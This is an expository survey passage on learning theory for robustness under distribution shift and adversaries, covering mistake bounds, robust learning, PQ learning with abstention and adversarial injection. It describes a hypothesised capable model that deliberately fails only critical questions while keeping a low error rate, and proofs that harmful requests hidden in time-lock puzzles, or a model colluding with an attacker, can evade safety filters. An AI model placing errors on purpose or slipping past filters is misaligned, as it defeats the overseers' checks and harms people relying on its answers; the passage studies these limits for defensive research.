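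A learner can still do badly even if it keeps learning and can correct each mistake as it goes. In a simple example, a learner has to judge whether loads are too heavy for a shelf. Loads range from 0 to 1, and the right answer is "too heavy" at or above some unknown limit and "fine" below it. After each guess, the learner receives the right answer.

This class of rules has VC dimension 1, because either answer is possible for a single load, but no limit makes the lighter of two loads too heavy and the heavier one fine. If the loads are independent random draws, the learner can do well by guessing with any limit that fits the answers so far. It can then be wrong only about a load between the heaviest that was fine and the lightest that was too heavy. The t-th load falls in that gap with probability at most 2/t, so over a million loads the learner will make fewer than 30 mistakes on average.

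An adversary who picks the loads can make the learner wrong every time. The first load is 0.5. If the learner says "too heavy", the right answer is "fine", and the limit must be above 0.5. The next load is 0.75. If the learner says "fine", the right answer is "too heavy", and the limit is between 0.5 and 0.75. The adversary then picks 0.625 and keeps halving the range. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) uses this construction to show that the number of mistakes has no bound, because any interval, however short, has a midpoint.

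If the adversary knows how the learner makes its guesses, it can predict them and fix a limit in advance that makes them all wrong, so it doesn't need to change the limit as it goes along. If the learner guesses at random, the adversary can pick the limit at random too, and the learner will be wrong half the time.

The Littlestone dimension measures how exposed a class of rules is to this kind of attack. Its definition uses a tree in which each node is an input and its two branches are the two possible right answers. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) defines the dimension as the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. The adversary walks down the tree, always taking the branch that makes the learner wrong. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that, for learners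 that don't guess at random, the dimension equals the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case. For the shelf, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is 1.

Some infinite classes of rules are much safer. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the example of rules that each answer "yes" to exactly one number. The learner can say "no" until it is wrong once, and then it knows the rule, so it makes at most one mistake.

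Limited precision also caps the number of mistakes. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, show that the exact cap is log₂ c, rounded down, for a learner that knows there are only c possible limits. A million possible limits would allow 19 mistakes. The learner achieves this by giving the answer that most of the remaining possible limits imply, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. The same strategy works for any finite class of rules, but the cap may be too high to help. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent up to 2^(16 billion) rules, so the guarantee would allow 16 billion mistakes.

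Much of the adversary's power comes from seeing each guess before choosing the next load. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) describes an adversary that must announce all its loads in advance. It can still force one mistake per level by listing the midpoints level by level, but a million loads contain only about 20 levels. According to *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning*, a learner that chooses the order can keep its mistakes to two.

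An agent faces the shelf problem whenever its safety depends on an unknown limit, such as how fast it can take a corner. The theory assumes that every mistake is survivable, so even a low cap on the number of mistakes gives little assurance of safety if one of them could be irreversible.

### Errors placed where they matter

A guarantee can fail to protect anyone even if the distribution never changes. Learning theory typically guarantees success in a fraction 1 − ε of cases and treats the failures as if they were random. In its 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at UK AISI argues that the worst case for safety is a capable model that can choose which cases to fail.

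Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions with an error rate of 0.1%, and ten of the questions are critical. If each answer is wrong independently with probability 0.1%, there is about a 1% chance that at least one critical answer is wrong. A model that chose its errors could get all ten critical questions wrong and the rest right, and its error rate would still be 0.1%. The density-ratio bound does not rule this out, because Q equals P and W is 1. More tests of the same kind would only confirm the 0.1% error rate.

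To fail only on the cases that matter, a model must be able to recognise them and have some reason to fail on them. The agenda does not claim that any existing model behaves this way, only that the usual guarantee would not rule it out. It suggests a simple remedy, averaging over many outputs so that no single answer decides anything. Averaging suits a forecast better than an action, and it would not remove an error the model made consistently. The team also considers continuing to train the model during deployment, but expects some dishonest answers to remain, and in a high-stakes setting one could be enough to cause harm.

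### Robust rules that are hard to find

Even when a robust rule exists, training may not find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why classifiers fail on slightly altered inputs: no robust rule exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet discovered the right algorithm.

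Recent proofs make a shortage of data a less likely explanation for failures after training, at least when the learner knows which alterations the attacker can make. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) show in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that the number of examples needed for robust learning is of the same order as for ordinary learning. The best earlier bound on that number could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

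A single rule trained to resist alterations can fail on new inputs, even when d = 1, because the attacker can look at the rule and pick an alteration that fools it. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead train many rules, each on a random subset of about half the data, and use the majority vote. The attacker then needs one alteration that fools at least half of the rules.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves that for some classes a learner may fail if it runs robust training fewer than 2^(d+1) − 1 times, however much data it has. For d = 20, that is about two million runs. The proof needs no hardness assumption, but it covers only learners that treat robust training as a black box. Many natural classes require far fewer runs.

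Other results show that finding a robust rule can take too much computation even when one exists. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task that has a robust rule, and for which an algorithm can learn a simple linear rule that works on ordinary inputs. Statistical-query algorithms learn only from averages over the data, as most standard training methods do. They need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the input to find a robust rule for this task. The proof uses no unproven assumption, but other kinds of algorithm might find a robust rule more efficiently.

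*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption so that its result covers every polynomial-time algorithm. This is roughly the assumption that no fast algorithm can recognise square numbers in arithmetic modulo N without knowing the prime factors of N. The learner's task is to distinguish random strings of bits from non-random strings that look random to anyone without a secret key. Each string also has an extra entry that gives the answer, so an ordinary learner can succeed by reading that entry. If an attacker changes it, the learner has to distinguish the strings themselves, which no fast algorithm can do without the key if the assumption holds. A rule with the key built in would still succeed.

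*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Under this assumption, it describes a classification task where an efficient rule tolerates changes to an eighth of the input's bits, but no efficient learner can find a rule that does noticeably better than chance under attack.

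They also prove a converse, that any task of this kind would yield a one-way function and therefore a way to encrypt messages. They would be surprised to find cryptography in ordinary image recognition, so they suggest that the right algorithm for natural tasks exists but has not been found yet. However, the converse counts a task as hard only if a single efficient attack defeats every efficient learner, so natural tasks could still be hard in a weaker sense.

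Limits on an attacker's computing power can also protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs classifiers whose errors an attacker with unlimited computing power could find, but a realistic attacker would usually miss.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

A developer who can't make a model robust might put a separate filter in front of it to block harmful requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models this fails if the filter runs much faster than the model. Given any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and an attacker whose prompts make the model produce harmful output, yet no such filter can tell those prompts from the innocent ones.

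The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These can be set quickly but take a fixed amount of step-by-step computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and recover the request hidden inside it, but the filter does not. The puzzle in the proof depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break it.

A filter that runs for longer could solve the puzzle, but Ball and colleagues reply that a developer with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead of the model. They also prove results against filters that may take any polynomial amount of time, provided the model cooperates with the attacker. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist if the model and attacker share a secret key, or that public-key encryption exists if the model has a public key, which the filter may also know.

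Filtering the model's answers has a similar limit. For any model, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This result again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs are contrived, but point out that flaws which looked just as artificial have later caused real damage. In 2016, for example, attackers used one to steal over $60 million through the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. This is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it does not show that ordinary training produces models that decode hidden requests. The theorems also do not cover defences that can inspect the model's weights.

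## What can be guaranteed if the learner may decline to answer?

An adversary can defeat a fixed rule by repeating an input that the rule gets wrong, but only if the rule has to answer. A rule that may abstain can decline the inputs it is likely to get wrong. Research on such rules, called selective classification, dates to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, and almost all of it assumed that test inputs would come from the training distribution P. In 2020 Goldwasser and colleagues dropped that assumption and proved the first guarantee that holds for any deployment distribution Q.

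### Errors on Q and abstentions on P

Their model is called PQ learning. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs an ordinary rule h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer, and it abstains on everything outside S. It succeeds if

Pr under P (x is outside S) + Pr under Q (x is in S and h(x) is wrong) ≤ ε.

A PQ learner for a class of rules must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever P and Q are and whichever rule in the class is correct. Success depends on both the error rate on Q and the abstention rate on P, because either one is easy to keep low by itself. A learner that always abstains makes no errors, but its abstention rate on P is 100%. If it always answers instead, an adversary can push its error rate on Q to 100%.

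Abstention is clearly necessary. If P produces the same input every time, the learner knows the answer for that input and can only guess about any other. The learner also needs to see the test inputs, though the reason is less obvious.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with rules that answer "yes" only inside some interval on a line. Suppose the learner has 10,000 labelled numbers from P and 10,000 unlabelled numbers from Q. If some training examples are "yes", the learner is unsure only about the two gaps between the outermost "yes" examples and the nearest "no" on each side. It can abstain in both gaps and make no errors. Neither gap contains a training example, so they very probably have little weight under P.

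If every training example is "no", the interval of "yes" inputs could lie in any gap between two neighbouring examples. A learner that abstains in every gap would decline almost every future input, including ordinary ones from P. If it answers "no" everywhere instead, the adversary can put the whole test set inside the interval.

A learner that sees the test inputs before answering can abstain in any gap that contains more than 100 of them and answer "no" everywhere else. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 100 errors, which is 1% of the test set. Fewer than 100 gaps can contain more than 100 test inputs each, and an average gap holds about one ten-thousandth of P, so the learner abstains on about 1% of P. An adversary who had seen the training examples could put the test inputs in the widest gaps, which would raise the abstention rate on P to about 5.6%.

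### How often the learner abstains in use

The definition limits abstentions on P because no useful limit on Q could hold in every case. If Q produces only inputs unlike anything in training, the learner may have to decline them all. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a relative limit instead:

abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q.

In the proof, an input is drawn from P and then, with probability equal to the total variation distance between P and Q, replaced by another. If the replacements are chosen suitably, the result is a draw from Q. The learner can abstain on the result only if it would have abstained on the original input or if the input was replaced.

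This limit can be very loose. Suppose a classifier learns which mushrooms are edible from equal numbers of images of 100 species, and the test images are split equally among ten species, nine familiar and one new. The total variation distance between the training and test images is 0.91, so the bound allows the classifier to abstain on 91% of test images, although it only needs to abstain on the 10% that show the new species.

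A second bound handles such cases better. For inputs that are at most Λ times as likely under Q as under P, it limits abstentions, as a share of all inputs from Q, to Λ times the abstention rate on P. Each familiar mushroom is ten times as common in use as in training, so if the learner abstains on 0.1% of P, the familiar mushrooms it declines make up at most 1% of the images it meets.

### The Rejectron algorithm

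Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends the method for intervals to any class with a finite VC dimension d:

1. Train a rule h that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rule c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many as possible of the test inputs that h still answers.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test set, abstain from now on wherever they disagree, and go back to step 2.
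4. Otherwise stop.

An ordinary training routine can carry out the search in step 2. The programmer builds an artificial data set in which each training input appears n + 1 times with h's answer, and each remaining test input appears once with the opposite of h's answer. Disagreeing with h on one training input then adds more errors than agreeing with it on the entire test set. The rule with the fewest errors on this data set is the result of the search.

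The errors are few because the correct rule is a candidate for c. It agrees with h on every training example, so the algorithm can't stop while h is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test set.

Rejectron rarely abstains on P because it never abstains on a training example. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a short list of rules can describe S. A set that is this simple to describe and contains all n training examples will very probably leave out only about d/(εn) of P, ignoring logarithmic factors. A smaller ε therefore means fewer errors but more abstentions, and the two balance when ε is about √(d/n).

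When P equals Q and the class contains a perfect rule, ordinary learning has an error of about d/n, so doubling the data halves the error. A PQ learner needs four times the data to halve its error, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general.

An example based on their proof shows why. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for exactly one whole number. P is uniform over the numbers 1 to 6,400, and Q is uniform over 1 to 80, a range that includes the "yes" number. A training set of 800 examples leaves about 70 of those 80 numbers unseen. If the learner abstains on the unseen numbers, it abstains on about 1.1% of P. If it answers "no" to them and the "yes" number is among them, it is wrong on 1.25% of Q. More test inputs would not help, because they have no labels.

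### An adversary who sees the model

In PQ learning the adversary chooses Q without seeing the trained rule. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version for a much stronger adversary. The learner first trains h. The adversary knows P, the training data, h, the correct rule and the learner's code. It takes n genuine draws from P and replaces as many as it likes with inputs of its own. Only then does the learner choose S. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the altered test set and the abstention rate on the original draws are both at most

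√(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

The guarantee holds even if the adversary has unlimited computing power and can work out in advance which S any test set would produce, because it covers every test set the adversary could submit. It also holds if the adversary adds correctly labelled examples to the training data.

For intervals, where d = 2, a million training examples and a million test inputs bring both rates below 1%. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, which is small by the standards of neural networks, the same formula requires about 800 billion of each.

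The theorem also assumes that some rule in the class is always right. Suppose instead that the best rule is wrong on up to a fraction η of inputs in training and in use. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can then guarantee a total of errors and abstentions below √(η/8), however much data it has.

For example, suppose ten inputs each make up 1% of the training data, always with the label "no". In use, only these ten appear, equally often, and the right label for one of them is now "yes". A rule that labels only that input "yes" is wrong on just 1% of the training data and never wrong in use. But the learner can't tell which input it is. It could abstain on all ten, which make up 10% of the training data, or answer "no" to all ten and be wrong on 10% of the inputs in use.

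Rejectron comes within a constant factor of the √η floor, but the constant is large. With η at 1%, its guarantee allows errors on about 30% of test inputs and abstentions on about 57% of inputs from P, even with unlimited data. The floor does not apply if a perfect rule produced the labels and some were recorded wrongly at random, because the learner can correct those errors with extra examples.

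### The handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a variant called URejectron, which chooses S without using labels. It searches for two rules that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and abstains where they disagree. It works with any separately trained classifier, including one with more than two labels, but it needs a more powerful training routine and may abstain on inputs that the classifier would have got right.

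The training data were 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Each of the two test sets had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first set were capitals. For the rest of the second set, an adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel very slightly in each.

The experiment used the simplest form of URejectron, which trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images and abstains on those that clearly look like test images. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate on both test sets and abstained on few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, then a leading method for selective classification, chooses when to abstain without looking at the test set. Its error rate was 0.81% on the capitals but 76.78% on the adversarial set.

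This confirms that seeing the test inputs helps against repetition, but the adversary made detection easy by sending thousands of nearly identical images. The simple version of URejectron also lacks the full algorithm's guarantee. Detectors without proofs have a poor record. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study that bypassed all ten detectors it examined.

### Accepting or refusing the whole test set

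Rejectron relies on a training routine that always finds the rule with the fewest errors. That task is NP-hard even for some very simple classes, so a learner may have enough data and still lack a fast way to use it. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for fast algorithms by asking less of the learner. Their learner sees the same data as a PQ learner, but it makes a single decision about the whole test set. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

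- If it accepts, its rule has an error of at most ε on Q.
- If Q equals P, it accepts.

The learner may refuse to answer after even a slight shift, and it has to judge its accuracy on the test distribution Q without any labels from Q.

One method compares moments, which are averages of products of a few input features. The learner refuses to answer if the moments of the test set differ noticeably from those of P. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as its answer. This works for classes in which every rule has one simple polynomial closely above it and another closely below it. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, its average is about the same under Q as under P. A polynomial that fits well in training therefore also fits well on the test set.

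Another method works for halfspaces, which are rules that label inputs "yes" on one side of a flat boundary and "no" on the other. The learner uses its training data to locate the boundary very precisely. It then accepts if few test inputs fall in the thin zone where the correct label is uncertain.

These methods need P to have a known, regular structure. Halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin are learnable in polynomial time if P is log-concave, a family that includes the Gaussian. For other halfspaces, the method takes somewhat longer and requires P to be Gaussian. For small decision trees, P must be uniform over strings of bits. Q can be any distribution in all three cases.

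Even with a well-behaved P, learning a rule and being able to vouch for it can take much longer than learning it alone. One example is monotone functions, where switching a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". With N bits, ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly √N, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner in their model needs time exponential in N.

### Why the two models are equally hard

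A PQ learner can decline individual test inputs. It can also judge a whole test set by counting how many inputs it declines and refusing the set if there are too many. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (May 2026) proved the converse in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. If a learner makes no assumptions about the training distribution P or the test distribution Q, any fast algorithm that accepts or refuses whole test sets yields a fast PQ learner, even though deciding input by input looks much harder.

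The construction starts by running the whole-set learner. If it accepts, its rule is good enough for every input. If it refuses, that is evidence that the test set was not drawn from P, because the learner would almost certainly have accepted one that was. Suppose the learner uses m test inputs. Replacing them one at a time with inputs from P turns a set it often refuses into one it nearly always accepts, so at least one of the m replacements must account for about 1/m of the total increase in the chance of acceptance. Whether the learner accepts or refuses with a given input in that position is therefore a weak test of whether the input came from P or Q.

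The new algorithm uses this weak test to sort inputs into branches. It then runs the whole-set learner again on the inputs in each branch, and continues until every branch ends in one of three ways:

- Hardly any of P reaches the branch. The algorithm abstains there, which adds little to its abstention rate on P.
- Hardly any of Q reaches the branch. The algorithm gives an arbitrary answer, which adds little to its error rate on Q.
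- The whole-set learner accepts. The algorithm uses the rule it supplies.

The equivalence implies that whole-set learning is hard, because PQ learning was already known to be hard. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade showed that a fast PQ learner for conjunctions would also give a fast way to learn DNF formulas. A conjunction is a rule such as "A and B and not C", and a DNF formula joins several conjunctions with "or". Learning DNF formulas from random examples is a long-standing problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

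Halfspaces are among the easiest rules to learn when P equals Q. But because every conjunction is also a halfspace, learning halfspaces under arbitrary shift is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, even for a learner that may refuse the whole test set. A fast algorithm for DNF formulas would remove this particular obstacle, but until someone finds one, fast learners need either assumptions about P or another source of information.

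### Asking for labels in advance

Klivans and colleagues show that label queries can supply that information. Before the test set arrives, the learner may query the correct label of any input, including inputs that P would never produce.

To learn a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, the learner asks for the labels of random points in all directions. It reflects each "no" point through the origin, leaves the "yes" points in place, and averages them all. The average is a vector almost exactly perpendicular to the boundary, so the learner uses it to estimate the boundary. It then answers only on inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that a small error in the estimate can't change the label.

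If nearly all the training inputs lie close to the boundary, the learner first rescales the space so that a fair share of them lie further away. It handles those inputs, then repeats the process on the remainder until almost none are left. A similar method works for halfspaces whose boundary does not pass through the origin. The whole procedure runs in polynomial time, with no assumptions about P or Q.

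This guarantee is stronger than PQ learning's in that every answer the learner gives is correct unless the procedure itself fails, which has a small probability. The learner also doesn't need a batch of test inputs to decide when to abstain. But somebody has to label the queries correctly. A random list of numbers is either inside a halfspace or outside it, but a random grid of pixels may not show anything a person could label. Klivans and colleagues' proof also covers only halfspaces.

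### Filtering when P is well behaved

If P has a known structure, a learner can sometimes decide whether to answer each input individually, without queries. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended the range of rules for which this is fast. The method first fits a rule to the training data. It then searches for a low-degree polynomial that, when set to zero on every input except those for which the rule's output is "yes", has a much larger average over the test set than over the training set. It does the same for "no". Such averages, which combine a rule's outputs with its inputs, are called Chow parameters.

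If such a polynomial exists, the method picks a cut-off for its value above which test inputs are at least R times as common as training inputs. It abstains on inputs above the cut-off and searches for another such polynomial, stopping when it finds none. Each round removes at least R times as much of Q as of P, and the rounds together can't remove more than all of Q. The total abstention rate on P is therefore at most about 1/R.

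A larger R weakens the limit on errors. Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong on 0.1% of training inputs and never in use. If the learner may abstain on 10% of P, the guarantee limits errors to about 2% of Q, plus a term that shrinks with more data. If it may abstain on only 1% of P, the limit rises to about 20%, plus that term.

For DNF formulas on uniformly random bits, the running time is now close to that of ordinary learning. The exponent in the running time of earlier PQ methods grew with the square root of the formula's size, while the new exponent grows only with the square of the logarithm of the size. The method also covers larger circuits with a fixed number of layers. Klivans and colleagues had named these circuits as a case where a fast whole-set learner existed but no fast PQ learner was known. It is still open whether the two models are equally hard for every fixed P.

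Chandrasekaran and colleagues require P to be a distribution on which polynomials rarely take extreme values. Gaussian distributions and independent random bits qualify. Photographs and text are much less regular, so the result does not yet provide a guarantee for deployed systems.

### What abstention costs

An adversary may still be able to make a learner abstain even when it can no longer cause errors. If an attacker sends a PQ learner many strange inputs, the learner can decline them and still answer nearly all the ordinary ones. A learner that accepts or refuses the whole test set at once is more vulnerable, because a small share of strange inputs may lead it to refuse everything. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a tolerant version of such a learner, which must accept when P and Q are close enough in total variation distance.

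The attacker may also be able to choose which ordinary inputs the learner declines. In the interval example, placing 101 test inputs in one gap makes the learner abstain on everything in that gap, including ordinary inputs. Even if the learner abstains on at most 1% of inputs from P, it could decline every input from a group that provides 1% of them.

Abstentions can also fall unfairly on some groups when there is no attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues mention commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph and were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training images showed mostly light-skinned ones. A PQ learner might decline to classify the dark-skinned faces. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning here and recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning. They also warn that the option to abstain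 could give designers an excuse not to collect representative data.

All of these guarantees hold only if the correct answers stay largely the same between training and use. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for detecting illegal images, because under American law an image's legality depends only on its content. If the law changed, old labels could be wrong, and the learner could apply them to familiar-looking images instead of abstaining.

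Unless it can query labels, the learner also has to see a batch of test inputs before it decides where to abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, against an adversary who sees the model, both the batch and the training set must contain on the order of d/ε² inputs for some classes. They leave open whether a much smaller batch is enough for PQ learning itself. A system that reviews a day's uploaded images overnight can wait for a batch and remove images later, but waiting is a serious problem for an agent, which usually has to respond to each input before the next one arrives and can't withdraw an action. An agent's actions also affect its later inputs, whereas the theorems treat the test set as fixed before the learner answers. A developer could apply PQ learning to recordings of complete episodes and flag the unfamiliar ones, but only after the agent had acted.

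*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea to imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert's actions, in settings where the environment's response to those actions may change arbitrarily. It draws the same conclusion from the hardness results, that without assumptions about the shift, a learner with a guarantee can't commit to an action everywhere. But an agent that stops can still affect its surroundings, as a car does when it stops on a motorway, whereas a classifier that declines to answer doesn't.

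The guarantees also limit only the number of errors, so an adversary can still try to place them where they do the most harm. Ruling out even one error in a batch of 10,000 would require an ε below one in 10,000. By the formula for an adversary who sees the model, learning even a class as simple as intervals would then require more than 10 billion training examples and as many test inputs.

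## What changes when chosen inputs arrive one at a time among ordinary ones?

A PQ learner sees a batch of test inputs before it decides where to abstain, but most systems have to respond to each input as it arrives. In 2023, Goel and colleagues introduced the adversarial injection model for this situation. The learner starts with a known class of rules, one of which is always right, and has no separate training set. It learns from a stream of T inputs, some ordinary and some chosen by an adversary.

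### How the model works

Before the stream starts, the adversary picks the correct rule and a distribution P for the ordinary inputs. Each round then has four steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input, without seeing the ordinary input that would otherwise arrive.
2. If it injects, it may choose any input at all. Otherwise, the input is a fresh draw from P.
3. The learner sees the input and answers "yes", answers "no" or abstains.
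4. The learner finds out the correct answer, but not whether the input was ordinary.

A wrong answer always counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary rather than injected by the adversary. The adversary may inject as many inputs as it likes, and the learner can never work out how many of its abstentions counted. Goel and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where declining an unfamiliar case is safer than guessing, but a system that declined ordinary patients would be of little use.

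If the adversary never injects anything, the inputs are random and the number of mistakes depends on the VC dimension, d. If it injects every input and the learner cannot abstain, the number of mistakes depends instead on the Littlestone dimension, which can be infinite even when d = 1. The injection model lies between these cases, and letting the learner abstain brings it much closer to the random one.

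The shelf problem shows why. The learner is never wrong if it abstains on every load between the heaviest that was fine and the lightest that was too heavy. Injected loads can only narrow this gap, so the limit for random loads still holds, but it now applies to abstentions instead of mistakes. On average, the learner abstains on fewer than 30 ordinary loads in a million rounds. An adversary gains nothing by repeatedly sending midpoints, because the learner isn't penalized for abstaining on them.

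Injected inputs can do harm even when all their labels are correct. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, study an adversary that looks at a random training set and adds correctly labelled points to it. The added points can make every known optimal learner for yes-or-no rules do worse than the optimum on fresh ordinary inputs. They do not affect learners whose guarantees need only uniform convergence, meaning that every rule's error on the sample is close to its true error.

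### Guessing when a mistake would be informative

A learner that abstains whenever it is in doubt does well on the shelf but, as in PQ learning, fails on intervals when every example so far is "no". In that case, it does better to answer "no" until it makes one mistake. The mistake shows roughly where the interval is, so the learner then needs to abstain only near the two ends.

Goel and colleagues turned this into a general method in which the learner answers if a mistake would remove a large share of the remaining uncertainty, and otherwise abstains. The learner keeps a set V of the rules it has not yet eliminated. Let ρₖ(V) be the probability that the rules in V can label k random draws from P in every possible way. For example, ρ₁(V) is the probability that the remaining rules disagree about a single ordinary input. For k above d, ρₖ(V) is zero, and ρ₀(V) is 1 as long as any rule remains.

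Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combine these probabilities into one measure of uncertainty, the weighted potential:

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V).

The designer chooses the number β. When an input x arrives, the learner computes the potential of the rules in V that output "yes" on x and the potential of those that output "no". If both potentials exceed three quarters of Θ(V), the learner abstains. Otherwise, it gives the answer with the larger potential. If that answer is wrong, the learner discards every rule in V that outputs it on x.

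For the shelf, Θ is 1 plus β times the share of ordinary loads that fall in the gap. A load inside the gap splits it in two, and the learner gives the answer that, if correct, would leave the larger part, so each mistake at least halves the gap. With β at one million, the learner never abstains while the gap holds more than a millionth of the ordinary loads, and it makes at most 20 mistakes before the gap shrinks below that share. After that, it rarely abstains on ordinary loads, because they almost never land in the gap.

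### Why mistakes and abstentions are both rare

The mistake bound follows from how far the potential can fall. It starts at no more than 1 + β + … + β^d, which is at most (1 + β)^d. It never drops below 1, because the correct rule always stays in V. Each mistake leaves the learner with the smaller of the two potentials, which is at most three quarters of the previous total. After M mistakes, therefore,

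1 ≤ (3/4)^M × (1 + β)^d, so M ≤ d·log(1 + β)/log(4/3).

This limit holds in every run, whatever the adversary does.

To bound the abstentions, take any k draws from P. If either the "yes" rules or the "no" rules can label them in every way, so can V. If both can, then V can also label the k draws together with x in every way. Adding this up over all k with the same weights gives

Θ(yes rules) + Θ(no rules) ≤ Θ(V) + E(x),

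where E(x) adds up, for k from 0 to d − 1, β^k times the probability that V can label x and k draws from P in every way.

The learner abstains only if the left side is more than 1.5 × Θ(V), which requires E(x) to be more than half of Θ(V). If x is ordinary, then x and k draws from P are together k + 1 draws from P. The average of E(x) is then ρ₁ + βρ₂ + … + β^(d−1)ρ_d, which is at most Θ(V)/β. By Markov's inequality, E(x) exceeds half of Θ(V) with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds, the learner therefore abstains on at most 2T/β ordinary inputs on average.

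For a million rounds, d = 10 and β = T, the learner is guaranteed to make at most 480 mistakes and to abstain on an average of at most two ordinary inputs, however many inputs the adversary injects. Making β a hundred times larger lowers the limit on average abstentions to 0.02 and raises the limit on mistakes to 640. The guarantee holds even if the adversary adapts to everything it has seen. The learner doesn't need the right answer after it abstains, because it updates V only after mistakes.

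The 2023 method made at most d² log T mistakes and abstained at most 6d times, or about 1,400 and 60 in this example. It worked on one ρₖ at a time, starting from ρ_d, with a separate limit on mistakes for each. Goel and colleagues conjectured that the number of mistakes could grow with d instead of d², and the weighted potential proves this.

### The cost of not knowing P

The learner needs detailed knowledge of P to compute these probabilities, and in practice nobody has it. Estimating them from past inputs is unreliable because the adversary chose some of those inputs. Suppose the learner estimates ρ₁ by removing each past input in turn and checking whether the remaining labels determine its label. If the adversary sends a thousand copies of one input, the remaining copies always determine the label of the one removed. The estimate can then fall almost to zero even though the labels of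 ordinary inputs are as uncertain as before.

Edelman and Goel's *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (February 2026) proved that no learner can fully make up for not knowing P. In their example, the inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each rule labels the nodes on one path down from the root "yes" and all other nodes "no". This class of rules has VC dimension 1.

With a million rounds, the adversary picks a random path and divides the stream into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. The inputs in each block are drawn at random from the 1,000 children of one node on the path, and only one of those children is on the path. Each new block uses the node one step further down the path. One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the adversary injects all the others.

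The learner can't tell which block is the ordinary one, so each abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting. Until the "yes" child has turned up, any answer it gives about a child it hasn't seen before has at least about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. What it learns in one block doesn't help in the next. The proof implies an average of at least about 200 errors, counting mistakes and ordinary abstentions together, and this minimum grows in proportion to √T. A learner that knew P would recognise the ordinary block and could abstain in the others without those abstentions counting. The weighted potential would limit it to 48 mistakes and an average of two ordinary abstentions.

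Blanchard and colleagues found a method that matches this lower bound up to a constant factor. The learner looks for sets of past inputs that could take any combination of labels if it forgot the ones it saw. Each such set of k inputs adds β^k to a new potential. This potential isn't divided by the length of the history, so copies can't dilute it. A new input multiplies the potential by at most 1 + β, and a mistake still cuts it by at least a quarter. For small β, the learner therefore makes at most about 3.5βT mistakes.

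The argument about abstentions relies on ordinary inputs being equally likely to arrive in any order. Among any i of them, at most about 2d/β are ones the learner would decline if they came last. The learner therefore declines the i-th ordinary input with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Adding this up over the stream limits the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs to about (2d/β) log T, and a refinement that gives older inputs more weight removes the logarithm.

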